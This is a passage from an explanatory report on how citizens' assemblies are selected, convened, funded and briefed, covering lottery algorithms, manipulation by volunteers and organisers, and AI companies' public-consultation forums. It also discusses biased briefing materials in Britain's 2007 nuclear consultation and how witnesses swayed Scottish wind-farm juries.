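Real pools are too large for this kind of reasoning because there are more than 10^139 ways to pick 100 people out of 1,000. The algorithm therefore starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats the process until no other panel would help.

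Flanigan and colleagues tested leximin on ten real pools against an older Sortition Foundation algorithm that picked members one at a time, choosing each to reduce the risk of breaking a quota later. The table shows four of the ten pools.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
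| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% or less | 4.7% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The older algorithm nearly excluded people who had several over-represented traits at once. Their chances of selection were typically at least 100 times lower than average. They could not fully make up for this by volunteering more often, because with average response rates of 2 to 5 per cent nobody can volunteer 100 times as often as the average person. The Sortition Foundation, where one of the paper's authors works, had used leximin for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

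### Drawing at random from every valid panel

Leximin fixes each volunteer's chance of serving, but not who serves with whom. In the example, a lottery among just four panels gives everyone the right chance:

1. A, B, J, K
2. C, D, J, L
3. E, G, K, M
4. F, H, L, M

Under this lottery A always serves with B and never with C. If A, B, J and K all worked for the same oil company, its employees would have a one-in-four chance of filling the whole panel. Another set of panels could give everyone the same individual chance of serving while keeping those four people apart. The details of the software determine which set is used.

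De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose giving every valid panel the same probability. The example has 81 valid panels, 45 paired and 36 mixed, so the oil company's chance of getting all four seats falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 81. Organisers can explain the method simply: draw four names, check the quotas, and start again if the group fails. Since 81 of the 495 possible groups of four are valid, this would take about six attempts. With a real pool it could take impractically long. The paper's algorithm instead counts how many valid panels include each person and uses the counts to build a panel one member at a time. Where it cannot track all the quotas this way, it redraws until the panel meets the rest.

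The drawback is that chances are less equal. In the example, G and H drop from 25 to 22 per cent and M from 50 to 44, while the others gain slightly. Across 47 real lotteries, the lowest chance anyone had was a median of 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent under leximin and 0.1 per cent under the older algorithm.

In return, drawing from every valid panel leaves the organiser less to adjust, because the quotas alone determine the lottery. It also copes better with traits nobody thought to balance. De Azevedo and Gölz hid one quota category at a time, such as age, and ran the algorithms without it. In many cases the leximin software had no chance of meeting the hidden quotas, because the few panels it could draw all happened to break them. Drawing from every valid panel always left some chance, though sometimes a tiny one.

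A second version of the algorithm keeps each person's chance of selection under leximin and makes the draw otherwise as random as possible, but it is slow. It ran on 48 of 86 real lotteries. The simpler version ran on 78, and its failures were mostly on pools with many quotas and large panels.

### Volunteers who lie

Volunteers report their own traits, and nobody can check an opinion. In the climate example from Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, a panel of ten has two seats for the four less concerned volunteers and eight for the 96 concerned ones. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly has about an 8 per cent chance of being picked (8/96). One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats and has a 40 per cent chance. If the liar is picked, the concerned side also gains a seat. No algorithm can remove this incentive, because filling the quotas requires giving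 better odds to groups that are underrepresented among volunteers.

Some algorithms make the problem much worse. If the earlier example had seven worried non-graduates and no unworried graduates, making 16 volunteers in all, every valid panel would be a paired one. A, a worried graduate, would have a 2/6 (33 per cent) chance of selection, and the seven worried non-graduates would have none. If A then claimed to be unworried, mixed panels would become possible, but only with A on them. Leximin is designed to raise the lowest chances, so it would use a mixed panel every time, and A would be certain to serve.

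Minimax, a rule that makes the highest chance as low as possible, would limit A's gain. But Flanigan and colleagues found that their version of it gave at least one volunteer no chance at all in each of eight real pools. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, designed a compromise called Goldilocks. It minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. The results for the altered example are easy to work out:

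| Rule | A's chance after lying | Lowest chance of any volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 14% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 78% | 11% |
| Goldilocks | 66% | 9% |
| Minimax | 50% | 7% |

In this tiny pool, every reduction in A's reward lowers the worst-placed volunteers' chance of selection. The trade-off was less severe in most of the real pools that Baharav and Flanigan tested, where Goldilocks came close to leximin on the lowest chance and to minimax on the highest.

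Volunteers need little information to improve their chances by lying. In simulations by Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, claiming the scarcest answer to every question worked well against leximin, even with large pools. In the worst case they constructed, a coordinated group could take almost half the seats for its own side. A company with many loyal employees could organise such a group, though the simulations do not estimate how many volunteers lie.

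Besides changing the rule, organisers can recruit more volunteers. This costs money but reduces each volunteer's chance of selection, and so the gain from lying. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that doubling the usual pool would help substantially, provided that the algorithm is not leximin. Organisers can also drop the quotas for the traits on which the pool is most skewed, but the panel may then be skewed in the same way.

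### Organisers who steer the draw

Organisers have more influence than any volunteer because they choose the quotas. In the assembly with 1,000 volunteers, a quota on opinion guarantees at least 16 seats for people who are not very concerned about climate change. Without it, they would get about five. The panel could match the population on age, sex and region with or without that quota.

The quota limits matter as well as the categories. If a group's quota is 16 to 20 seats, an algorithm might choose only panels with exactly 16 members from that group. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia suggest also requiring that the group average 18 seats across the whole lottery. Setting the quota at exactly 18 would be simpler, but tight quotas reduce the number of valid panels, sometimes to none.

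An organiser can guard against suspicion by publishing the quotas before sending invitations. But volunteers who know the quotas can work out which answers will improve their odds of selection.

An organiser who draws the panel in private can also rerun the software until a convenient panel appears. If one valid panel in ten would suit the convener, ten draws have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one that does. A public draw prevents this. For an assembly in Michigan, the organiser, of by for*, and the leximin researchers turned the computed lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels. Lottery machines then picked the three digits of the winning number. Volunteers could look up how many panels they were on, so someone on 47 panels could see that their chance of selection was 4.7 per cent.

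Rounding the probabilities to fit a list changes people's chances slightly. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) proved that for leximin the loss of fairness can be kept small. Drawing from every valid panel is harder to do in public, because there are too many to list. De Azevedo and Gölz propose publishing a random sample of them instead. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 listed panels, this would almost certainly keep everyone within 2.5 percentage points of their proper chance. In either case, onlookers see only the final draw and have to trust the data and software behind the list.

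A panel can match the population without having been drawn at random. *Sortition and its Principles* (Gąsiorowska, 2023) compared selection methods and found that almost all the assemblies were representative, but that some had not given people even nearly equal chances of being selected.

The best-known breach happened in Ireland. The polling company RED C recruited 99 members and 99 substitutes for the Citizens' Assembly by knocking on doors in assigned areas. But in December 2017 and January 2018, one recruiter found seven replacement members by phoning people suggested by friends and family, according to The Irish Times' *Seven members of Citizens' Assembly removed*. RED C audited its own work and concluded that this was an isolated incident. The seven had attended only one meeting, on how referendums are held, after the assembly had finished its work on abortion. The Pro Life Campaign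 nevertheless said the revelations put a "question mark" over the planned abortion referendum, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018). There had also been doubts about an earlier Irish body, whose supposedly random members included a married couple and next-door neighbours, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Ireland’s Citizens’ Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change* (2018).

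### Members who drop out

The Irish recruiter had an opportunity to skew the draw because so many members left. The Citizens' Assembly had 99 seats for citizens and replaced 53 members after its first meeting in October 2016, according to its *Selection of Members*.

Dropouts also upset the balance set by the quotas, because some groups leave more often than others. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education were more likely to drop out. The paper suggests that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope with an illness, a cancelled babysitter or a last-minute shift at work.

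Organisers usually keep alternates in reserve to replace members who drop out. Some draw an entire second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out. They then simulate many possible sets of dropouts and look for the alternates that would, on average, best restore the quotas. In tests on real assemblies, this kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates.

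The dropout estimates are imperfect because the historical data are patchy. Errors do little harm if the algorithm measures how far a panel falls from its quotas, but they can do a lot of harm if it only checks whether the panel meets every quota. The method also gives up some randomness, because it picks the most useful alternates instead of drawing them by lot. An organiser who controlled the estimates could therefore influence who was chosen as an alternate.

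Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead try to choose the original panel so that it stays representative whoever leaves. With either approach, organisers settle the line-up before the first meeting, so they don't have to rush to find replacements between sessions.

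## Who convenes the body, pays for it and sets its question

The convener decides whether to hold a jury, what to ask it, how long it will last and, usually, who will run it. These choices can determine much of the outcome before any invitations go out, however fair the lottery that selects the jurors.

### Choices made before anyone meets

A convener can avoid recommendations it fears by not calling an assembly. Over about a decade, Ireland held a constitutional convention and five citizens' assemblies, which made recommendations on 18 topics. Only the government can call another assembly, as Saintraint (2026) explains in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, and the current government has chosen not to. Campaigners have much less to criticise when no jury meets than when a jury is biased.

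The convener usually picks the subject from its own agenda. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, lists agenda-setting as the first point at which powerful groups can capture a mini-public. They can commission one for show, or choose an issue on which voters already trust them. Bargaining between politicians can also decide the subject. The Irish assembly took up abortion because an independent MP made it a condition of supporting a minority government.

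The European Commission, the EU's executive, held six citizens' panels between late 2022 and 2025. It picked topics from policies its departments were already working on, provided the department was willing to take part. Petit and Oleart (2026) add in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that organisers can also influence the choice. The consultancy Missions Publiques lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as the topic, and then helped run that panel.

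The wording of the question matters most. In 2023 the Commission asked 150 citizens what vision, principles and actions should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question assumed that somebody should develop them. Leaving out an option in this way can reverse a result. Suppose that 55 members of a 100-person panel would ban a device, 30 would license it and 15 would leave it alone. If the remit allows only licensing or leaving it alone, and the 55 choose the stricter of the two, licensing wins by 85 votes to 15. The convener can then truthfully announce overwhelming support for licensing, although only 30 members ranked it first.

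Only one of the virtual worlds panel's 23 recommendations called for binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies, while more than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that an institution uses a panel to suggest public backing for a policy it already had. They attended every session, and they are plainly right that the Commission's question did not let the panel oppose virtual worlds. But no second panel discussed the subject with an open question, so nobody knows how many of the 150 members would have done so.

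Conveners can also limit a panel's influence through its timing and the kind of answer it may give. In February 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 citizens to discuss AI, two months after the EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Their task was to write broad "visions" for the EU's next five-year agenda instead of specific recommendations. Britain's 2007 consultation on nuclear power raised a similar doubt about whether the answers could affect the decision, because the government announced its own preference at the outset.

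Time and money are less visible controls. *Holding this space* (Parry, 2024) draws on interviews with 25 professional organisers, who mentioned time more often than any other constraint. Many accepted it as a fact of political life, but Parry points out that whoever controls the time also controls how far a discussion can go. When time runs short, facilitators set awkward subjects aside and never return to them. One interviewee described a climate discussion that left no room to question economic growth. Budgets usually end with the last session, leaving no money to check what the convener does with the recommendations.

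The convener also chooses who is in charge. In Ireland the prime minister appoints the assembly's chair and secretary, who make the main decisions about running it. This does not fit well with the OECD's guideline that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority should run the process. Irish civil servants told Saintraint and her colleague Jane Suiter that the state already trusts them to run its core institutions. They have a point, since hiring a private firm would not necessarily make the process more independent.

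### Organisers who live on contracts

The broadest study of these pressures, Parry and Curato's *Deliberative Integrity* (2024), draws on 62 interviews with people around the world who had commissioned, designed, run, evaluated, advised on or campaigned for mini-publics. The Australian Research Council, a public body, funded it. Parry and Curato identify five risks, which often occur together.

The first risk is economic pressure on organisers. According to Curato's summary, *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, some interviewees had felt compelled to accept jobs with narrow remits, too little time or predetermined outcomes, because turning them down could have endangered their organisation's finances. The second is control by the commissioning body, which may restrict the remit, the experts or the information. The third is "orthodoxy of design", the study's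 term for organisers applying a standard method without regard to local conditions or participants. The fourth is poor governance, because it is often unclear who picked the experts, set the agenda or drafted the report. The last is uncertainty about what the recommendations will lead to, which can leave members disillusioned and make the exercise look symbolic.

Parry's article draws on 25 interviews from the same research project, in which interviewees describe this pressure. One organiser, whom Parry calls Maggie, had spent six days with a jury when the commissioning authority began to worry that the jurors would answer no. The authority wanted a "maybe" instead. She refused, and called the episode the worst experience of her career. Another interviewee recalled an authority that wanted changes to the citizens' final report and threatened not to pay the contractors until it got them. A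 third worked with an enthusiastic junior official whose superiors, it turned out, wanted the process to fail. Some commissioners asked organisers or jurors to sign non-disclosure agreements, which interviewees regarded as a clear warning sign.

Several organisers had used their reputation to win better conditions, and a few had threatened to leave. Parry concludes that organisers have more power to push back than earlier research suggested. But only one of the 25 had walked out of an active contract, after an authority insisted on a method that the organisers thought unsuitable for the community. Others argued that it was better to work under poor conditions and try to improve them than to leave the job to someone else. This may be sensible in each case, but it means a convener can expect most organisers to stay.

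The interviews do not show how common such pressure is. Parry and her colleagues found the interviewees through their own contacts, and organisers have an obvious reason to say they stood firm. But they also have a reason to keep quiet about interference, because stories like Maggie's make their product look less trustworthy.

The interviewees disagreed about whether commercial firms are worse than non-profits. One pointed out that non-profits also have to meet funding targets. An organiser's experience may matter more than whether it is commercial, because established organisers can refuse a job or quarrel with a client and newcomers often cannot. Some interviewees feared that large consultancies would enter the market as mini-publics became popular, and would care less about the method's principles.

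### Meta's Community Forums

A company that convenes a body on its own conduct can choose the question, the budget and the partner, and then decide what to do with the answer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done this since 2022 in a series called Community Forums. The pilot ran from February to April that year, with three groups spread across five countries, according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. The later forums are deliberative polls, which Meta runs with James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. Participants in these polls rate proposals before and after the discussions and do not vote on a joint verdict.

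| Forum | Countries | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, early 2022 | 5 | 257 | Meta's approach to misleading climate posts |
| Bullying and harassment, December 2022 | 32 | 6,488 | Platform owners' duties in virtual worlds |
| Generative AI, October 2023 | 4 | 1,545 | Principles for how AI deals with users |
| Generative AI, October 2024 | 5 | 887 | How AI agents and users should interact |
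| AI glasses, November 2025 | 1 | 319 | What the glasses record and who sets the rules |
| AI agents, with other companies, November 2025 | 2 | 503 | How people want to use AI agents |

Meta chooses the topics. It looks for questions that are important, involve hard trade-offs and affect a whole area of policy, not just one product. It focused the large 2022 forum on closed virtual spaces because it wanted advice for products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform.

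That forum put 56 proposals to people in 23 languages. The main issue was how far platform owners should police "members-only" spaces. Support for giving owners access to video from these spaces rose from 59 to 71 per cent, and support for acting against creators who allowed repeated bullying rose from 57 to 67 per cent, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Fewer people backed harsher measures, with 43 per cent wanting to remove the spaces altogether and 45 per cent wanting to ban their creators from making new ones.

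Stanford also counted a ban on earning money from such spaces among the punishments that participants "declined to endorse", although 54 per cent supported it, up from 49. A citizens' jury voting by simple majority would have adopted the ban. In a deliberative poll, the people who write up the results decide how much support counts as a recommendation.

As an example of what the forum changed, Meta cites "mute assist", a tool that uses automatic speech detection in Horizon's public worlds, and says the forum played a direct role in its decision to add it. The effect on the product is real but modest, and it concerns public worlds, which were not the forum's main subject. Meta's overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, includes no comparable example for the two on generative AI. The company says it passes the findings to its teams and that long-term questions may take time to influence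 decisions.

About 60 per cent of participants in the 2023 forum had already used ChatGPT, and the others were more cautious, for example about letting chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, the two groups' views were generally closer together (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

In all ten national samples from Meta's forums since 2023, more people thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives after the forum than before it. The rise ranged from about one percentage point in South Africa to nearly 12 in Turkey. In the United States, the share rose from 50 to 54 per cent in 2023 and from 38 to 47 per cent in 2025 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Some of this may come simply from learning about an unfamiliar technology. But a company that sells AI gains from such a rise whatever the participants recommend, which gives it a reason to hold more forums. Stanford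 surveyed a control group before and after the 2025 event, but its report compares the two groups only beforehand, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the forum.

The 2025 forum on AI glasses, a product that Meta sells, shows how the options offered to participants can shape the result. Participants considered three ways for the glasses to record. After the discussions, 86 per cent supported recording only when the wearer asks, and 16 per cent supported letting the glasses determine when to record. On use in public, 68 per cent thought people should decide for themselves based on social norms, 39 per cent supported government rules and 24 per cent wanted companies to decide. Participants could support more than one option.

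Few people wanted companies to set the rules or the glasses to record on their own, so these answers do not simply favour Meta. But the most popular answer on public use would require the least of the manufacturer. None of the proposals in Stanford's report would keep the glasses out of particular places or require bystanders' consent, although participants repeatedly raised other people's privacy. One in five participants agreed that the discussion platform, which uses software instead of a human facilitator, had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

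The forum on AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, involved Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Civil society groups and academics checked the briefing materials, and some served as experts. Participants in India and the United States were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones unless the user had to approve the final step. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced a second round for 2026 with more companies, without mentioning who had paid for the first. Several companies together are less able to tailor a question to one firm's product, but they share an interest in how governments regulate them.

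### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2023 the non-profit branch of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, invited proposals for democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The teams designed their own methods, but OpenAI supplied a list of suggested questions and limited the exercise to rules within the law.

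The programme tested methods and did not produce one set of public recommendations. The teams built tools such as video discussion interfaces and a platform on which crowds could audit AI models. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reports that the teams found that opinions sometimes changed from day to day, that the right participants were hard to reach across digital and cultural divides, and that polarised groups seldom agreed. In January 2024 OpenAI formed a team called Collective Alignment to continue the work, according to Reuters's *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024). The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach would allow.

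Anthropic's exercise had the most direct connection to a model. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic then trained a model on them and compared it with one trained on the principles its staff had written. Landemore reports that the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas. The two organisations set the task, so the participants had a say in how a chatbot should behave but not in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

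Anthropic did not use this method for its new constitution, published in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, much as the company had written the old one. In 2025 an AI interviewer had asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for, but Anthropic did not choose these users by lot, and they did not discuss the questions with each other. The company had shown that ordinary people could write usable principles, and it had the means to ask many more of them, but its own staff still made the decision.

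Even the non-profit partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, was not entirely separate from Anthropic. By 2025 one of its co-founders, Saffron Huang, was also a researcher at the company, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* This is not improper, but people who know how to consult the public about AI are as scarce as people who know how to regulate it, and AI companies employ both.

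### The case for company forums, and the reply

Landemore thinks governments are too slow and companies should therefore begin consulting the public now, as the first step in a three-tier plan that would later involve citizens' assemblies. Her main argument is that these companies have two-way contact with more people than any government ever has. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and Google and Meta claim similar numbers of monthly users.

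Reaching more people does little to make the results more accurate, however. If the 6,488 people in the 2022 forum had been a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would have been about 1.2 percentage points. Asking 900 million people would barely improve on that, and the answers would come from those who use the product and choose to reply. Large numbers do help in comparing regions and small groups, which is hard to do well with 6,000 people spread over 32 countries.

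A company forum can take a single weekend, but Meta and Stanford published the results of the 2022, 2023 and glasses forums six or seven months after each event. Still, a company can act on the results without a parliament's approval, by changing a setting or retraining a model, and this is probably the best argument for such forums.

Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's programme, argues that companies also have a commercial reason to listen, because public anxiety about AI now threatens its adoption. But Rose (2026) concedes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many early efforts were treated as "nice to have" and were easy to keep separate from important decisions. This admission carries some weight because Rose is a supporter with inside knowledge.

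Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* sets out the critics' reply that nobody would trust an oil company to commission and fund the process that decides how to regulate oil companies. Even if the company never interfered in the discussions, it would still choose the questions. OpenAI's suggested questions left out subjects on which it faced heavy criticism, including transparency, the copyright of training data and the use of resources. OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. The article concludes that forums on rules for a whole industry may be a new form of lobbying, in which companies use the public's voice.

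The article makes an exception for a company's internal affairs. It suggests asking ChatGPT's users and employees whether OpenAI should outsource the labelling of toxic content to low-paid workers in Kenya. This distinction is helpful for judging the forum on Meta's glasses. Only Meta can decide when its glasses record, so asking people about that gives them some influence where they had none. The forum also asked whether governments should make the rules, and the answer to that question can serve as evidence in a debate in which Meta has a large stake.

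### Protecting the money and the question

Separating the funder from the convener, as with the Nuffield jury, is the simplest protection. If an industry has to pay, several funders with opposing interests, such as companies, trade unions and consumer groups, would be better than several companies. An authority that deposits the whole sum with a third party before the first session cannot threaten to withhold payment over the final report.

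An independent board can guard the remit. Curato's summary of the 62 interviews recommends independent oversight bodies, among other measures. Existing boards often have a narrower job. In the Meta forums, advisory committees vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts, but Meta had already picked the subject. A board would need the right to see the draft question, add options such as doing nothing or banning the product, and publish its objections if the convener refused. The convener should not appoint all its members. Junius studied the permanent citizens' dialogue in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, and found that dividing power among several bodies that watch each other can considerably reduce the danger of capture, but that scarce media coverage left the dialogue more exposed. His evidence is what people involved told him about the threats, and he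 did not set out to find proven cases of capture.

The most thorough protection is to let citizens set the question themselves, as a standing citizens' council does in Ostbelgien. Another option is to take the decision to convene away from the authorities. Under one model that Carnegie UK proposes for Britain's parliaments, a petition with enough signatures would trigger a mini-public. This would overcome the problem, seen in Ireland, of a government that prefers not to ask. It would also help groups that are good at collecting signatures, including well-funded lobbies, so someone independent would still have to turn the petition into a fair question.

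Any organiser can take smaller steps. Some of Parry's interviewees let members choose experts, write their own code of conduct and keep sole control of the final report. One said panellists soon become "better defenders of the process than we are", because they notice attempts to steer them and complain. Parry cautions that members usually exercise these freedoms within a method, timetable and subject that somebody else has chosen.

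Organisers can also insist on a written agreement at the start that covers the time available, the convener's duty to respond and the limits on interference. Each organiser now negotiates this alone. Parry, Curato and Dryzek observe in *Governance of Deliberative Mini-Publics* that there are no generally accepted standards for running mini-publics, and people in the field disagree about whether to write some. Common rules would give a small firm something to cite when a client makes demands, but opponents fear that they would stop organisers adapting to local conditions.

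Ireland's experience suggests some benefits to running citizens' assemblies without a law that fixes how they work. Because there was no such law, civil servants were able to negotiate improvements from one assembly to the next. They brought recruitment in-house, started paying members and admitted non-citizen residents to assemblies on non-constitutional subjects. The lack of a law also allows the present government to hold no assembly at all. Establishing an assembly in law would help, but Saintraint notes that even Belgium's permanent bodies depend heavily on politicians' willingness to use them.

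## The evidence the jurors hear

After the convener sets the question, somebody has to decide what the jurors will learn about it. Jurors can do little of this themselves at first, because newcomers to a subject rarely notice what a briefing leaves out. Some start out knowing very little. Before the British government's 2007 discussion events on nuclear power, a fifth of the 949 participants did not know that nuclear power stations were already generating electricity in Britain, according to World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy*.

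Jurors get their evidence mainly from briefing papers and witnesses. In *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023) count the arguments of campaigners and the experiences of people affected as evidence, along with what experts write and say. The organiser usually drafts the papers and shows them to an advisory group whose members represent different interests. This group often suggests witnesses too, whom the organiser then tries to recruit.

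Roberts reports in *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* that the number of experts ranges from fewer than ten to more than 100. Organisers usually describe how they recruited the citizens, but Roberts found no comparable account of how they identified and chose the experts, so outsiders often cannot check the choice of experts.

### Talking Energy

In 2003 the British government promised a full public consultation before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It consulted in 2006 and announced that July that nuclear power had a role to play. Greenpeace took the government to the High Court, where the judge called the process "misleading" and "seriously flawed". Crucial information about the cost of new stations and the handling of their waste had become available only after the consultation, according to World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously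 flawed'*.

The court gave its judgment on 15 February 2007, according to both Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) and the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*. The Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the code of conduct of Britain's Market Research Society and later ruled on the second consultation, mistakenly dated the judgment to September 2006.

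The government began again in May 2007, under the name Talking Energy. It published a document giving its preliminary view that energy companies should have the option of building new nuclear stations. It also hired the research firm Opinion Leader to find out what the public thought after hearing the arguments. Days before the events, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and WWF pulled out of the consultation and called it a "public-relations stitch-up".

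The events took place on 8 September in nine UK cities. Participants received handouts, watched slides and short films, talked in groups and voted on handheld pads. The exercise was much larger and shorter than a citizens' jury, but participants depended on the materials in the same way. In the votes, 44 per cent agreed that giving companies the option was in the public interest and 37 per cent disagreed. Over the day, the share who were "very concerned" about safety and security fell from 61 to 53 per cent, and the share very concerned about new nuclear waste fell from 69 to 60 per cent.

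Greenpeace complained that the materials were misleading and designed to produce the result the government wanted. The society's code requires research firms to take reasonable steps to avoid leading people towards a particular answer. The Board reasoned that a firm supplying information for a discussion must therefore make it accurate, balanced and comprehensive.

Opinion Leader had overall responsibility for drafting the written materials. Officials reviewed the drafts, some from its client, the business department, and some from the Central Office of Information, which managed the contract. A citizens' advisory board met three times, and 30 members of the public attended a trial run, mainly to test whether the materials were easy to understand.

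The main check on bias was a group of outsiders that included environmental groups, the nuclear industry, trade unions, energy companies and an academic. They received early drafts, attended a workshop three days later and had four more days to send written comments. Then they received a revised draft and had five days to respond. Officials at the department, which had already declared its preference, read this last round of comments, decided how to respond and proposed changes to the text. Opinion Leader approved the changes in meetings or over the phone without having seen all the comments, and the outsiders never saw the final drafts.

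The Board accepted that officials were best placed to deal with technical points. But Opinion Leader could not know whether the comments it had not seen raised other problems that someone independent should have considered. The firm had also failed to check statements against easily accessible sources or review the finished materials as a whole. It had not recorded who asked for each change, when and why, so it could not judge the combined effect of many small edits. In the Board's opinion, some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, creating "a material risk of respondents being led towards a particular answer". It ruled that the firm had breached the code and that the breach was not minor.

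The Board did not list the statements it thought misleading. Greenpeace (2007) gave many examples in its complaint, though it was not neutral, since it campaigned against nuclear power. One handout contained the claim that nuclear power could make a significant contribution to Britain's long-term carbon targets. Greenpeace objected that the handout omitted the number of stations this would take. The Sustainable Development Commission, the government's own adviser, had calculated that replacing the existing stations would cut emissions by only 4 per cent from their 1990 level. Greenpeace also objected that the designers had used green for both nuclear power and renewables, and blue for coal, oil and gas. A participant in Newcastle recalled that the film played "doom ridden music" behind the alternative views and relaxing music behind the government's.

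The Board did not rule that anyone had slanted the materials on purpose, or that the materials had changed the votes. People may have become less worried because they learned something true about safety. Nobody can tell whether that happened without a comparison group that used other materials.

The government said the Society had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints, according to *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* in Research Live, the Society's own magazine. Opinion Leader did not accept the ruling on the fifth. The energy department argued that the events were one part of a much wider consultation, and the government kept its decision. A spokesman also pointed out, as the Board had acknowledged, that there were no proper guidelines for this kind of research.

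The Board told Opinion Leader to correct its procedures, but the code applied only to the research firm, not to the department whose officials had managed the last round of comments.

### How far witnesses sway a panel

Between October 2013 and February 2014, researchers held three citizens' juries in Scotland, with 47 members in all, to draw up principles for deciding about wind farms. Each jury heard five witnesses on one Saturday and spent another Saturday, two or three weeks later, discussing the issue and agreeing its principles. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, asked the jurors the same questions at four points. The table shows average support for wind power, on a scale from −12 to 12.

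| Town | Wind farms nearby | Start | After the witnesses | After the break | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | None built or planned | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | One proposed | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | A large one operating | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| All jurors | | 2.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

About four-fifths of the overall fall in support happened on the day the witnesses spoke. The line-up was balanced, with one witness giving an impartial overview, two in favour of wind power and two against. Average support still fell in all three towns that day, although the fall in Aberfeldy was not statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues suggest that most jurors began slightly in favour and then found the subject more complicated than they had expected. Even a balanced set of witnesses can therefore move a jury in one direction, so a shift in opinion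 is not in itself a sign of bias.

Differences in the witnesses cannot explain the difference between the towns, because all three juries heard much the same case, apart from two changes of speaker. The Helensburgh jury was unbalanced from the start. The recruitment company found that most of the people who failed to turn up had been moderate supporters of wind power, and one juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". Evidence against wind farms may have had more effect there because few jurors would argue with it.

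The first Saturday also included small-group discussion, so the jurors influenced each other as well. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2011 Irish experiment in which a control group received the same information packs as the participants but did not meet to deliberate. Its members changed their minds less. Thompson and colleagues think jurors pay more attention to evidence when they expect to defend their views to others.

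Recruiting the Scottish witnesses was difficult. The organisers approached 25 people to find seven, all men, one of whom sat on the board overseeing the project. The organisers asked for slides in advance, but no witness sent them. Some jurors and witnesses doubted that the supposedly neutral speaker was neutral. In interviews afterwards, each witness described their own evidence as sound and complained about other people's.

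In *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023) studied how far members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 took up what experts told them. They used software to sort more than 380,000 words of recorded speech into topics. When an expert spoke almost entirely about one topic, that topic filled about half of a later question session. Opening speeches and other items had no such effect. Müller and colleagues conclude that experts structure the discussion but do not dominate it.

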